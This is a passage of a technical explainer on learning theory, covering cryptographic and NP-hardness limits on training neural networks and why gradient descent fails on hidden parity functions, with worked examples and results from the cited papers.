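The functions in this argument may need fairly complicated circuits. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) looked for the simplest functions that are hard to learn. It started from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt messages of her own and collect as many pairs of coded and plain messages as she likes. If she could learn the decryption function from these examples, she could read other people's messages.

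A toy version of the RSA cipher uses the public numbers 33 and 3. To encrypt 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The key's owner knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can use this to work out the secret exponent, 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. In real use, the number in place of 33 has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors.

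Kearns and Valiant ask the learner only for the last bit of the message, which is 0 here because 4 is even. They also simplify the target by including powers of the coded message in the input. In the toy version, the remainders of 31, 31² and 31⁴ are 31, 4 and 16. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the owner only needs to multiply these remainders. The product, 31 × 4 × 16 = 1,984, leaves a remainder of 4. The extra input doesn't help the eavesdropper, who could have computed the powers herself. But it allows a circuit of threshold units with a fixed number of layers to do the decryption, if the secret exponent is built in. Kearns and Valiant describe such circuits as a simplified form of neural network.

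An earlier theorem shows that anyone who can guess the last bit even slightly better than chance can recover the whole message. An efficient learner that predicted these circuits' outputs slightly better than chance would therefore break RSA. This holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so using a larger network, or a model that isn't a network, doesn't help. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows, under similar assumptions, that letting the learner request the label of any input doesn't help either.

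### What the cryptographic results assume

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that they exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A proof that they exist would also settle the famous open question of whether P equals NP, by showing that it does not. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Checking whether a key fits the examples is quick, so if P equalled NP, finding the key would be quick too, and there would be no pseudorandom functions. The evidence for them is that codebreakers have failed for decades to find efficient attacks on the best candidates.

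The results for RSA need a more specific assumption, which would no longer hold if someone built a large quantum computer. All the results concern how difficulty grows with key length, so they don't guarantee that a particular cipher is safe at a particular key length.

If the assumptions hold, the limit applies to every efficient learner without the key, including people, so it cannot show that people can learn something that machines cannot. It covers only learning from inputs and outputs, so it does not apply to someone who steals the key. Parity functions differ because some efficient algorithms learn them easily, although gradient descent does not.

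### Fitting three units to data

Other results concern the apparently easier task of finding weights that fit the training data, whether or not they predict new data well. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) considers a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. It proves that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. An efficient method for solving it would show that P equals NP.

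Blum and Rivest's proof converts a puzzle into training data. The puzzle is to divide items between two teams so that no group on a given list ends up entirely on one team. For items A, B and C and the groups {A, B} and {B, C}, one solution puts B on the first team and A and C on the second. Each item gets one input bit. The network must output "no" when exactly one bit is on, and "yes" when no bit is on or when the bits that are on are exactly those of one group.

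A solution to the puzzle gives suitable weights. Each hidden unit is assigned to one team, with a weight of −1 for each member of that team and 3, the number of items, for every other item. It outputs "no" when its weighted sum falls below −½. The output unit gives "yes" if neither hidden unit outputs "no".

| Input (A, B, C) | Required answer | Sum for team {B} | Sum for team {A, C} | Network's answer |
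|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | 3 | −1 | no |
| 0, 1, 0 | no | −1 | 3 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | 3 | −1 | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | 2 | 2 | yes |

Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a solution to the puzzle. For each single item, at least one hidden unit must output "no", and the item goes on that unit's team. Suppose a whole group landed on one team. The unit doesn't output "no" for the empty input, whose sum is 0, so its cut-off is at most 0. Each group member's weight is below the cut-off and therefore negative, so adding these weights gives a sum that is lower still. The unit would then output "no" for the group, but the correct answer is "yes", so no group can be entirely on one team. Six further examples, using three extra inputs, prevent the output unit from combining the hidden units in some other way.

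### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, every efficient training algorithm fails on some data sets, but these may be artificial encodings of other problems that nobody would meet in practice. The cryptographic results go beyond the worst case, because a learner fails for a typical key, not just for a few unusual ones. But they don't show how often useful tasks resemble ciphers.

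Blum and Rivest took their theorem as support for the view that training is intrinsically difficult, and thought that methods that process one example at a time would probably be slow. They also pointed out that the difficulty depends on the network as well as the data, so a different network may be easy to train on the same data. For instance, fitting a network whose output unit computes the XOR of two hidden units can also be NP-complete, but a single threshold unit can fit the same data if its inputs include the products of all pairs of the original inputs. The XOR of two threshold units depends only on whether their two sums, measured from the thresholds, have the same sign. The sign of the product of these sums gives the answer, and that product is a weighted sum of single inputs and products of pairs. Standard methods then find the weights in polynomial time.

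A much larger network makes fitting easy for a more general reason. Livni and colleagues consider a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. They fix the earlier weights at random and train only the output weights, so each example gives one linear equation in the output weights. There are at least as many unknowns as equations, and because the hidden units are nonlinear, we can reasonably expect the equations to be independent. If they are, they have a solution for any labels, and finding it doesn't require searching a rugged loss landscape.

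Livni and colleagues warn that networks of this size "will overfit in any reasonable scenario", meaning that they will fit the training data and fail on new inputs. Very large networks have since often predicted well. But an easy fit doesn't guarantee good predictions, since the same method would fit the outputs of a cipher. Livni and colleagues also report that, under a different complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a two-layer network computes, even if the number of hidden units grows very slowly with the number of inputs. This holds even if the learner may use a far larger network.

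These results depend on large weights, and some restricted classes have efficient learners. Livni and colleagues prove that two-layer networks with smooth S-shaped units can be learned in polynomial time if the total weight entering each unit stays below a fixed limit. Networks of fixed depth whose units square their input are also learnable in polynomial time, because each one computes a polynomial and the learner can solve for its coefficients. However, with 784 inputs and a depth of three, the polynomial has degree up to eight, and the method works in a space of about 10²³ dimensions, which makes it impractical despite its polynomial running time. Conversely, an NP-complete problem can be easy on ordinary data.

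### Failing to reach the lowest possible loss

In 2025 a theorem appeared that names SGD and Adam directly. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, study the risk, which is the average loss over all the data the network might meet. They ask whether training brings the risk down to the lowest level that any weights could achieve. For every architecture they consider, they prove that

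P( inf over n of L(Θₙ) > inf over θ of L(θ) ) > 0,

where Θₙ stands for the weights after n steps, L for the risk, and "inf" for the lowest level reached or approached. In words, there is a positive probability that the risk stays above the optimum by some fixed margin, however long training continues.

The theorem covers fully connected networks with at least one hidden layer and random starting weights. Each unit's output must stay constant over some range of inputs. The most popular example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs must lie in a bounded range, and the best prediction must vary with the input. The theorem holds for any learning rates.

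The proof relies on dead units. If a ReLU's sum is negative for every possible input, its output and slope are always 0. When this happens to a whole hidden layer, the network gives the same output for every input. The gradient is also zero for all the weights leading into that layer, and neither SGD nor Adam changes a weight whose gradient has always been zero. Training can still adjust the later weights, but the network can do no better than the best constant answer, which is worse than the optimum when the right answer varies.

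The probability of this depends strongly on layer width. After the first hidden layer, the signals entering a ReLU layer are never negative, so the layer is dead if all its weights and the constants added to its sums start out negative. A layer of w units that follows another layer of w units has w² weights and w constants. If each is equally likely to start positive or negative, the layer dies in this way with probability 2 to the power −w(w + 1). With two units per layer, this probability is 1/64, and among 300 such layers at least one is dead with probability above 99%. With 100 units per layer, the probability that a given layer dies in this way is about 10⁻³⁰⁴⁰. Layers can die in other ways too, but this calculation shows why Do and colleagues get a probability close to one only for networks that are extremely deep for their width.

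Networks can be useful despite this theorem. When a layer dies, engineers can see that the output never varies and start again with new random weights. The theorem does not establish how close the risk comes to the optimum in other runs. Its standard of success is also far stricter than anyone needs in practice. If the best possible weights give a risk of 0.020 and training settles at 0.021, training has failed by this standard, although the network may be excellent. The theorem also does not cover many modern architectures, because they have connections that carry signals past a layer.

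### The long worry about local minima

For decades, researchers feared that training would get stuck at a poor local minimum. According to Pascanu and colleagues, this fear returned in the 1990s and early 2000s as a reason to doubt neural networks altogether. The first successes with deep networks seemed to confirm that the problem was serious, because researchers had pretrained the layers one at a time and assumed that this put the weights near a good minimum. Soon afterwards, others found that careful starting weights and a well-chosen optimizer were enough to train deep networks without pretraining.

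Theorists then tried to explain why. Some used arguments from statistical physics to suggest that in large networks nearly all local minima are about as good as the global one. In one well-known experiment, researchers moved the weights in a straight line from their starting values to their trained values, and the loss fell all the way, as it would in a simple bowl. Later work questioned that result.

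Bad local minima exist. Do and colleagues cite proofs that these minima are common in the loss landscapes of networks with ReLUs, and similar results for smooth units. Livni and colleagues note that even a single unit can have exponentially many. The sceptics were therefore right that gradient training has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest loss, but wrong to expect large networks to perform badly without one.

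Picturing the loss as a single bowl is also too simple. Pascanu and colleagues describe more recent work in which training has two stages, a short one that jumps between valleys of the loss and a much longer one that descends within a single valley. They say the choice of optimizer can send the same network into a different valley during the first stage.

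## Why gradient descent cannot find a hidden parity

Parity functions can show how much the choice of learner matters, because gradient descent on averaged data fails to learn them but simple algebra succeeds. A good cipher can't show this, because every efficient learner fails on it.

In the hidden-parity problem, each example is a random string of n bits, and a secret subset of the n positions determines its label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees labeled examples and must predict the labels of new strings. With 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰.

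### Finding the subset by elimination

Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 is in the secret subset and 0 if it is not, and define s₂, s₃ and s₄ in the same way. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Here are four examples with four bits:

| Example | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 1 | s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

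Adding the first equation to the last cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, the third gives s₄ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The secret subset is positions 1 and 3.

This method is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. It needs only slightly more than n examples, because each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. For 100 bits, the chance that any wrong subset still fits after 110 examples is below one in a thousand. The number of operations grows as n³, so 100 bits require about a million.

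Neural networks can represent the answer too. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer with ten ReLUs per input bit, more than enough to compute any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits, where elimination would need about 40 examples, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

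### A near miss scores no better than a guess

We can write the labels as +1 for even and −1 for odd. Two functions are uncorrelated if the average of their product is zero. The table compares the parity of bit 1 alone with the parity of bits 1 and 2.

| Input | Parity of bit 1 | Parity of bits 1 and 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0, 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
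| 1, 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The products add up to zero, so the two parities agree on exactly half the inputs. The same holds for any two different parities. Their product is the parity of the positions that belong to only one of the two subsets. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the product's sign, so the product is +1 as often as −1.

If the secret contains 50 positions, a learner that predicts using only 49 of them is right half the time. A learner that has found none is also right half the time, so accuracy doesn't show that the first learner is close.

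### How little the gradient depends on the secret

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient gives almost no hint either. Let p(x) be the network's output on input x, h(x) the correct label, and ½(p(x) − h(x))² the loss. For any one weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes as that weight rises. The slope of the average loss is then

E[(p(x) − h(x)) · g(x)] = E[p(x) · g(x)] − E[h(x) · g(x)].

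The first term on the right doesn't involve the label, so it is the same for every secret. Only the second term, the correlation between h and g, depends on the subset.

Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space, and Pythagoras's theorem limits how closely a vector can align with many perpendicular directions at once. For parities, this means that the squared correlations between g and all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most E[g(x)²]. For example, with two bits, suppose g is 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere. Its correlation with each of the four parities (counting the empty subset, whose label is always +1) is either ¼ or −¼. The four squares add up to ¼, which is also the average of g².

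The average squared correlation is therefore at most E[g(x)²]/2ⁿ. Adding up over all the weights gives

Var ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where Var is the variance of the gradient when the secret is random, and G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the list of g values for all the weights.

At n = 100 the variance is at most about 10⁻³⁰ × G², so the secret typically changes the gradient by at most the square root of that, about 10⁻¹⁵ × G. An average over a million random examples has a sampling error of roughly 10⁻³ × G, which is a trillion times larger. Reducing the error to the size of that change would take about 10³⁰ examples, as many as there are subsets.

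The derivation doesn't depend on the network's layout or current weights, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless G becomes astronomically large. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for common classification losses. They also cite an earlier theorem of Shamir's in which the inputs are real numbers and the label is a periodic function, such as a cosine, of a hidden weighted sum. The gradient is again almost the same for every target. The difficulty requires the secret to be random, because a designer who knew the subset in advance could put the answer in the starting weights.

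The search is like a treasure hunt on a huge island with a gadget that shows "warmer" or "colder" after each step. The gadget gives the true answer once in 10¹⁵ presses and a random one otherwise. In principle the hunter could average the replies to recover the true answer, but this would take around 10³⁰ presses at any one spot.

A parity also has no useful intermediate steps. A network learning to recognize dogs can first learn to detect fur and ears, each of which lowers the loss a little, but learning the parity of only part of the secret subset doesn't lower the loss at all. (The problem changes if the training data also include the answers to intermediate steps.) This picture and the previous one are intuitions, not proofs. This one considers only partial subsets as intermediate steps, whereas the Pythagorean argument covers every function that a weight's slope could involve.

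### Learning from averages alone

The variance bound alone doesn't prove that training fails, because exact arithmetic on exact averages would preserve even a difference of 10⁻¹⁵. Abbe and Sandon add that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of individual inputs. A proof of failure has to assume that the learner receives the gradient with limited precision.

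Michael Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model sets such a limit. An SQ algorithm submits queries instead of seeing examples. A query q(x, y) is any function of an input and its label with values between −1 and 1, and the algorithm receives the average of q over the data, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. For example, a query could measure how often the label is 1 when bit 7 is on. The error need not be random, and the lower bound assumes that it can take whatever value within the tolerance most hinders the algorithm.

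The bound follows from the same use of Pythagoras's theorem. Any query has a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of the parities. For all the others, the reply can be the value it would have if the labels were coin flips, because that value is within the tolerance. Such a reply rules out at most 1/τ² subsets, so an algorithm that finds the secret with T queries must satisfy, up to a constant factor,

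T/τ² ≥ 2ⁿ.

With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the 10³⁰ subsets, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries. At a billion queries a second, this would take tens of millions of years.

Gradient descent on averages fits this model because each weight's slope is the average of a function of the input and label. A step that computes a million slopes counts as a million queries, so the bound still requires about 10¹⁸ steps. The bound holds however the learner uses the replies, so it applies equally to plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon if they receive the same averages. It assumes that the training procedure supplies only approximate averages, so it may not apply when batches are very small or gradients are very precise.

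Unlike the results on ciphers, this theorem would hold even if P equalled NP, because it concerns only the number of queries, not the computation between them. It does not apply to learners that see individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination, which solves the problem in polynomial time.

### Wrong labels

Learning from averages has the advantage of tolerating errors in the data. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, every correlation with the label shrinks to 80% of its true size, but its sign and relative strength stay the same. Elimination has no such tolerance. Changing the last label in the four-bit example from 0 to 1 gives s₃ = 0, and then s₂ = 1, s₄ = 1 and s₁ = 0. The resulting subset, positions 2 and 4, is wrong about every bit.

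*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* proves that some algorithms outside the SQ model can also cope with random errors in the labels. It gives an algorithm that learns parities from noisy labels in slightly less than exponential time. For one special family of parities, this algorithm takes polynomial time, whereas the best SQ algorithm needs a number of steps that grows slightly faster than any polynomial. The gap is small, and no known method learns general noisy parities efficiently.

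### When only a few bits matter

In a sparse parity, the secret subset has only k positions, with k much smaller than n. There are then far fewer candidates. Among 100 bits there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. For a fixed k, the number grows roughly as n to the power k, and the lower bound shrinks to match:

T/τ² ≥ nᵏ, up to a constant factor.

This is polynomial in n if k is fixed, but it grows quickly with k. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion subsets. The number of examples needed to identify the subset grows only in proportion to k times the logarithm of n. In principle, fifteen or twenty labels contain enough information to identify three positions among 50.

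Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit. They trained 15 kinds of network with SGD, drawing fresh examples at every step. These included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, and single units whose output rises and falls like a sine wave. The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered. The batch size ranged from 1 to 1,024.

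With the best of four learning rates, every combination of these settings learned the parity with 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. Transformers trained with Adam also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. In further tests, three-layer networks whose hidden units square their input learned parities of up to four bits within 20,000 steps. Four-layer versions learned parities of up to six bits within 50,000 steps, and a parity of seven bits out of 30 within 500,000.

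On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, although the networks were given no indication that only a few bits mattered. The exponent was larger on longer strings, so the experiments don't establish that the number of steps ordinary SGD needs grows only as fast as the lower bound.

The networks also learned when Barak and colleagues randomly flipped labels, in one case 49% of them. The networks were therefore almost certainly not using elimination.

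### Progress that the accuracy doesn't show

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then shot up. Several findings contradict the explanation that the network searches at random until it finds the parity by chance. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs of one experiment. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which random examples followed. And if each hidden unit were searching separately, a network with ten times as many units should finish about ten times sooner, but the researchers found no such speed-up with up to three million units.

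Their explanation is that the relevant weights grow slowly from the beginning. The simplest case is a single ReLU whose weights all start at 1, with bits written as +1 and −1 and the label equal to the product of the relevant bits. For this calculation the loss is minus the label times the output. The slope for a given weight is then minus the average of

label × (that weight's bit) × (1 if the sum of the bits is positive, otherwise 0).

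Suppose there are five bits and the label is the product of bits 1 and 2. For the weight of bit 1, multiplying the label by bit 1 cancels that bit and leaves only bit 2. A single bit correlates fairly strongly with whether the sum is positive, and the slope is −3/16. For the weight of bit 3, multiplying the label by bit 3 gives a product of three bits, which correlates more weakly with the sign of the sum, and the slope is +1/16. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three by a third as much.

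A single ReLU cannot compute the parity, but the relevant bits can be identified from its first gradient. As n and k grow, the gap between the slopes for relevant and irrelevant bits shrinks, roughly as n to the power −(k − 1)/2, so detecting it takes about n to the power k − 1 examples. Barak and colleagues used this gap to prove that a two-layer network can learn sparse parities when k is even, from starting weights that are all +1 or −1 in a particular symmetric pattern. The proof requires batches of about nᵏ examples. Their experiments succeeded with much smaller batches, but there is no proof for the general case.

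With small batches, the noise in any one step hides the gap, but the gap's effect builds up over many steps. If the slopes stay roughly the same, a relevant weight drifts in one direction by a distance proportional to the number of steps. The random part of each weight's movement grows only with the square root of that number, so the drift eventually exceeds it. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training and found that it rose steadily while the accuracy was still flat. The accuracy improved only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the others. For one simplified kind of network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of training.

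When k is small, the weights therefore do pass through intermediate stages, even though none of them improves the predictions. But a secret chosen as a random subset of 100 bits usually contains about 50 of them, and the drift is then far too weak for any feasible amount of training to reveal.

### A faster optimizer on the same problem

If the relevant weights are growing all along, a better optimizer might make them grow faster. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) tested one designed to do this. A layer's gradient is a matrix that can be split into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. Egalitarian gradient descent (EGD) keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1, so that no direction lags behind. Muon does something similar, but with a running average of gradients and a faster approximation.

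Suppose, as a simplified model, that the loss is a thousand times less curved in one direction than in another. Plain gradient descent must keep its learning rate low enough for the more curved direction, so it can take thousands of steps along the flatter one. Rescaling the two directions removes that delay.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob trained two-layer ReLU networks on three sparse parities, with batches of 32. The table gives the number of epochs (passes through the training data) each method needed to reach 95% accuracy on new data.

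| Bits (n) | Bits that matter (k) | Possible subsets | SGD epochs | EGD epochs | Saving in epochs | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 79,800 | 7,873 | 109 | 72 times | 14.5 times |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 1,784 | 115 | 15.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 5,273 | 254 | 21 times | 5 times |

The savings in time are smaller because splitting the matrix makes each EGD epoch four to six times slower. A variant that uses less compute, by only rescaling the columns of the gradient matrix, also worked well on the first two problems but never reached 95% on the third.

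These are large gains, but they don't show that EGD changes how training time grows with n and k. Both n and k change from row to row, as do the learning rate and some other settings. SGD was more than four times faster on the second problem than on the first, although the second has twice as many possible subsets. The runs also reused a fixed set of examples, so their epochs can't be compared with Barak and colleagues' step counts. A test of scaling would hold k fixed, increase n over a wide range and tune each optimizer separately at every size.

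The theory limits what such a test could find. EGD computes its updates from the gradient, so if it receives only averages with a fixed tolerance, the same lower bound of about nᵏ applies to it as to SGD. Strengthening a weak direction also strengthens the noise in that direction. An optimizer could still scale better than ordinary SGD in practice, because SGD performed worse on longer strings than the bound requires, but the published results establish only a shorter delay.

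## How batch size, precision and starting weights change the verdict

The lower bound for parities assumes that the learner receives only approximate averages over the data. In real training, SGD computes each gradient from a batch of one to thousands of examples and the computer rounds the result, so the learner receives something between approximate averages and individual examples. Abbe and Sandon's two theorems, one positive and one negative, cover the extremes. Both concern plain gradient steps, so the difference comes from the information each gradient contains about the data, not from the optimizer in the narrow sense.

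### A network that runs a program while it trains

Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, show how to build a network on which SGD with one example per step imitates any efficient learning algorithm and reaches almost the same accuracy. The designer chooses the layout and starting weights without knowing the target, so the starting weights contain a program for learning rather than the answer. One network can even work for every family of targets that is learnable within fixed limits on examples and computing time.

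The network needs a part that computes and a part that stores information. The computing units output 2 when their weighted sum exceeds 1.5 and −2 when it is below −1.5, with a smooth curve in between. If 2 means true and −2 means false, a unit can compute "and" by adding its two inputs and subtracting 2. The sum is 2 when both inputs are true, −2 when one is, and −6 when neither is. To compute "or", the unit adds 2 instead. Every sum falls where the curve's slope is zero, so SGD never changes the weights leading into these units.

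Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight. Two paths lead from this weight to the output, and the circuit can shut either path by using a control unit to cancel its signal. The gradient along a shut path is zero, so its weights stay the same. When a path is open and the network's answer is wrong, the SGD step, at the learning rate Abbe and Sandon chose, negates every weight on that path, which flips the bit.

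When the network's answer is right, the gradient is zero and the step can't store anything. So while the circuit is still collecting data, it picks a random label for each input and outputs the opposite. The network's answer is then wrong only when the random label is correct, and in that case the step stores the input with that label. About half the examples are not stored, but those that are form a fair sample, and all their labels are correct.

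To learn a parity, SGD in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. The circuit stores examples until it can write any new input as a sum of stored inputs, modulo 2. The new input's label is then the sum of those stored inputs' labels. For example, 1010 is the sum of 1100 and 0110. If both of those have label 1, the label of 1010 is 1 + 1 = 0. For 100-bit inputs, the memory needs 10,100 bits for 100 labeled examples and a few more for a counter, and training takes about 200 examples.

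Abbe and Sandon cite Raz's theorem that any learner of parities needs either memory that grows as n² or exponentially many examples. A network with far fewer than n² weights of ordinary precision can compute any parity, but it has too little memory to learn one by SGD in polynomial time.

The construction still works if every weight is off by up to 1/(n²t) at every step, where t is the number of examples. However, Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD fails on parities if it updates far fewer than n/log n weights per step, and that updating a number proportional to n is enough.

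### The failure theorem for averaged gradients

The negative theorem depends on cross-predictability (CP), the average squared correlation between two randomly picked members of a family of functions. Two randomly picked parities are the same with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise uncorrelated, so their cross-predictability is 2⁻ⁿ. For parities of exactly k bits, it is one divided by the number of subsets of size k.

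If a batch of m random examples takes the place of all inputs, the formula becomes

CPₘ = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) · CP.

The 1/m arises because the correlation is an average of m products of labels, each +1 or −1. Squaring that average gives m² terms, and m of these are a product multiplied by itself, which is always 1. When m = 1, CPₘ is 1 for every family, so the theorem places no useful limit on SGD with a batch size of one.

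The other quantity is the junk flow (JF). Suppose we replace every label with a coin flip and run the same training. At each step we take the root-mean-square length of the update that a single example would cause. The junk flow is the sum of these lengths over the whole run. It limits how far training could push the weights when there is nothing to learn.

Abbe and Sandon add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight at every step and prove that

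error ≥ 1/2 − (JF/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

The proof compares training on the real labels with training on coin flips. In each step, the two average updates typically differ by at most the root-mean-square length multiplied by the fourth root of CPₘ. If σ is much larger than this difference, the noise makes the two steps almost impossible to tell apart. Over the whole run, the chances of telling them apart add up to at most the last term in the bound. Training on coin flips gives an error of one half, so training on the real labels can reduce the error below one half by at most this term. For parities, the Pythagorean argument gives a sharper bound by replacing the fourth root with a square root.

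### What the bound gives for a real training run

With a batch of 10,000 and negligible cross-predictability, the fourth root is 0.1. If JF/σ is 1, the error is at least 40%. When JF/σ reaches 5, the bound falls to zero and rules out nothing. JF/σ reaches 5 in five steps if the typical update from one example is as long as σ. Keeping the bound above zero for a million such steps would require a batch of more than 10²⁵ examples.

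The theorem is about how difficulty grows with n. The junk flow JF is at most T√E · A, where T is the number of steps, E the number of weights, and A a limit on the size of each weight's update. If T, E, A and 1/σ all grow polynomially in n, so does JF/σ. The bound then approaches one half if 1/m + CP shrinks faster than every power of 1/n, or at least as fast as a high enough power.

For parities and exact averages, Abbe and Sandon also show that, when the number of bits n is sufficiently large, gradient descent fails if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10), and the learning rate and slopes are at most 2^(n/10). The step limit is about a billion at 300 bits, but only 1,024 at 100 bits and eight at 30 bits. Yet the networks that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained already did no better than guessing at around 30 bits. Training can fail even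 where an asymptotic theorem gives no useful limit, so anyone who cites the theorem against a real system needs to put in that system's numbers.

Every condition in the theorem is needed. A network of unlimited size could contain a separate part for each possible secret, and one trained for unlimited steps might eventually find the answer by chance. Without noise, a designer could set the weights so that tiny early differences grew over time. Very large gradients would have much the same effect as a very high learning rate.

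However, the noise can be exponentially small. The failure comes from averaging, which leaves so little information about the secret that even this noise hides it. Errors of that size in the labels would not explain the failure, because Gaussian elimination could round them away.

### Between one example and the average

Most real training uses batches of dozens to thousands of examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, determine what SGD can learn for most combinations of batch size b and precision ρ. They limit each example's slopes to between −1 and 1 and round the batch average to a multiple of ρ. Their main results are:

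- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual examples.
- If bρ² > C · log(Tp/δ), SGD can do no more than an SQ algorithm with Tp queries and a tolerance of ρ/8. Here T is the number of steps, p the number of weights, δ a small allowance for extra error, and C an unspecified constant.

One example changes the average over a batch of b examples by about 1/b. If the rounding precision ρ is much finer than that, the effect of each example survives. The batch average also differs from the average over all possible data by about 1/√b. If ρ is much coarser than that, the rounded result could just as well have come from the full average, so no trace of individual examples remains. The question is unresolved for batch sizes between roughly 1/ρ and 1/ρ².

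The table shows how wide this gap is. L stands for C · log(Tp/δ).

| Bits of precision | ρ | Can imitate any learner from examples | No stronger than SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/256 | b below 32 | b above 65,536 × L |
| 16 | 1/65,536 | b below 8,192 | b above 4.3 billion × L |
| 24 | 1/16,777,216 | b below 2.1 million | b above 2.8 × 10¹⁴ × L |

Each extra bit of precision doubles the largest batch size at which SGD can still imitate any learner. With exact arithmetic, SGD could do this at any finite batch size.

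The positive result requires a way to recover an individual example from averages. Abbe and colleagues design networks whose slopes show what fraction of a batch has a given property, precisely enough to give exact counts. Suppose each example, including its label, is a string of four bits, and the first batch is 0110, 0101, 1100 and 1011. Half the strings begin with 1, so the procedure chooses 1 or 0 as the first bit with equal probability. Suppose it chooses 1 and then draws a new batch of 1001, 0010, 0111 and 0100. A quarter of these begin with 1, which means exactly one string does. The fractions that begin with 1 and also have a 1 in the second, third and fourth positions are 0, 0 and ¼, so that string must be 1001.

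If several strings had begun with 1, the procedure would have chosen a second bit in the same way and drawn another batch. If none had, it would have tried again with a new batch. The resulting example has the same distribution as one drawn directly from the data. Once SGD can collect individual examples, it can run any learning algorithm on them, including elimination.

To recover 110 examples of 100 bits each with a failure probability of at most 1%, the proof allows about 11 million batches. The number of batches is large but still polynomial, which is all the theorem requires.

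Gradient descent that uses the same m examples at every step, rather than choosing them at random, can also imitate any learner from m examples if the gradient precision ρ is below 1/(8m). It is therefore too simple to say that SGD can learn parities and GD cannot. That holds when SGD uses single examples and GD uses noisy averages over very large batches, but precision matters as much as batch size.

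### A fixed parity and ordinary starting weights

The networks in these positive theorems are built to run a program, whereas engineers usually draw their starting weights at random. The SQ bound doesn't tell us whether training from random weights will find one particular parity, such as the parity of all n bits, because the bound concerns a secret drawn from many candidates. When there is only one candidate, a learner can return it without looking at any data. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a proof that a fixed parity is hard to learn therefore has to assume something about the network and its starting weights.

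If swapping input positions doesn't change the distribution of the starting weights, and training treats all inputs alike, then by symmetry the chance of success is the same for every subset of a given size. Any fixed set of 50 positions out of 100 is then as hard as one chosen at random from the roughly 10²⁹ sets of that size. Shoshani and Shamir report that Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) used this kind of argument to prove that certain fixed parities are hard. But there are only 100 subsets of 99 positions and one of all 100, so symmetry gives no useful bound for the full parity.

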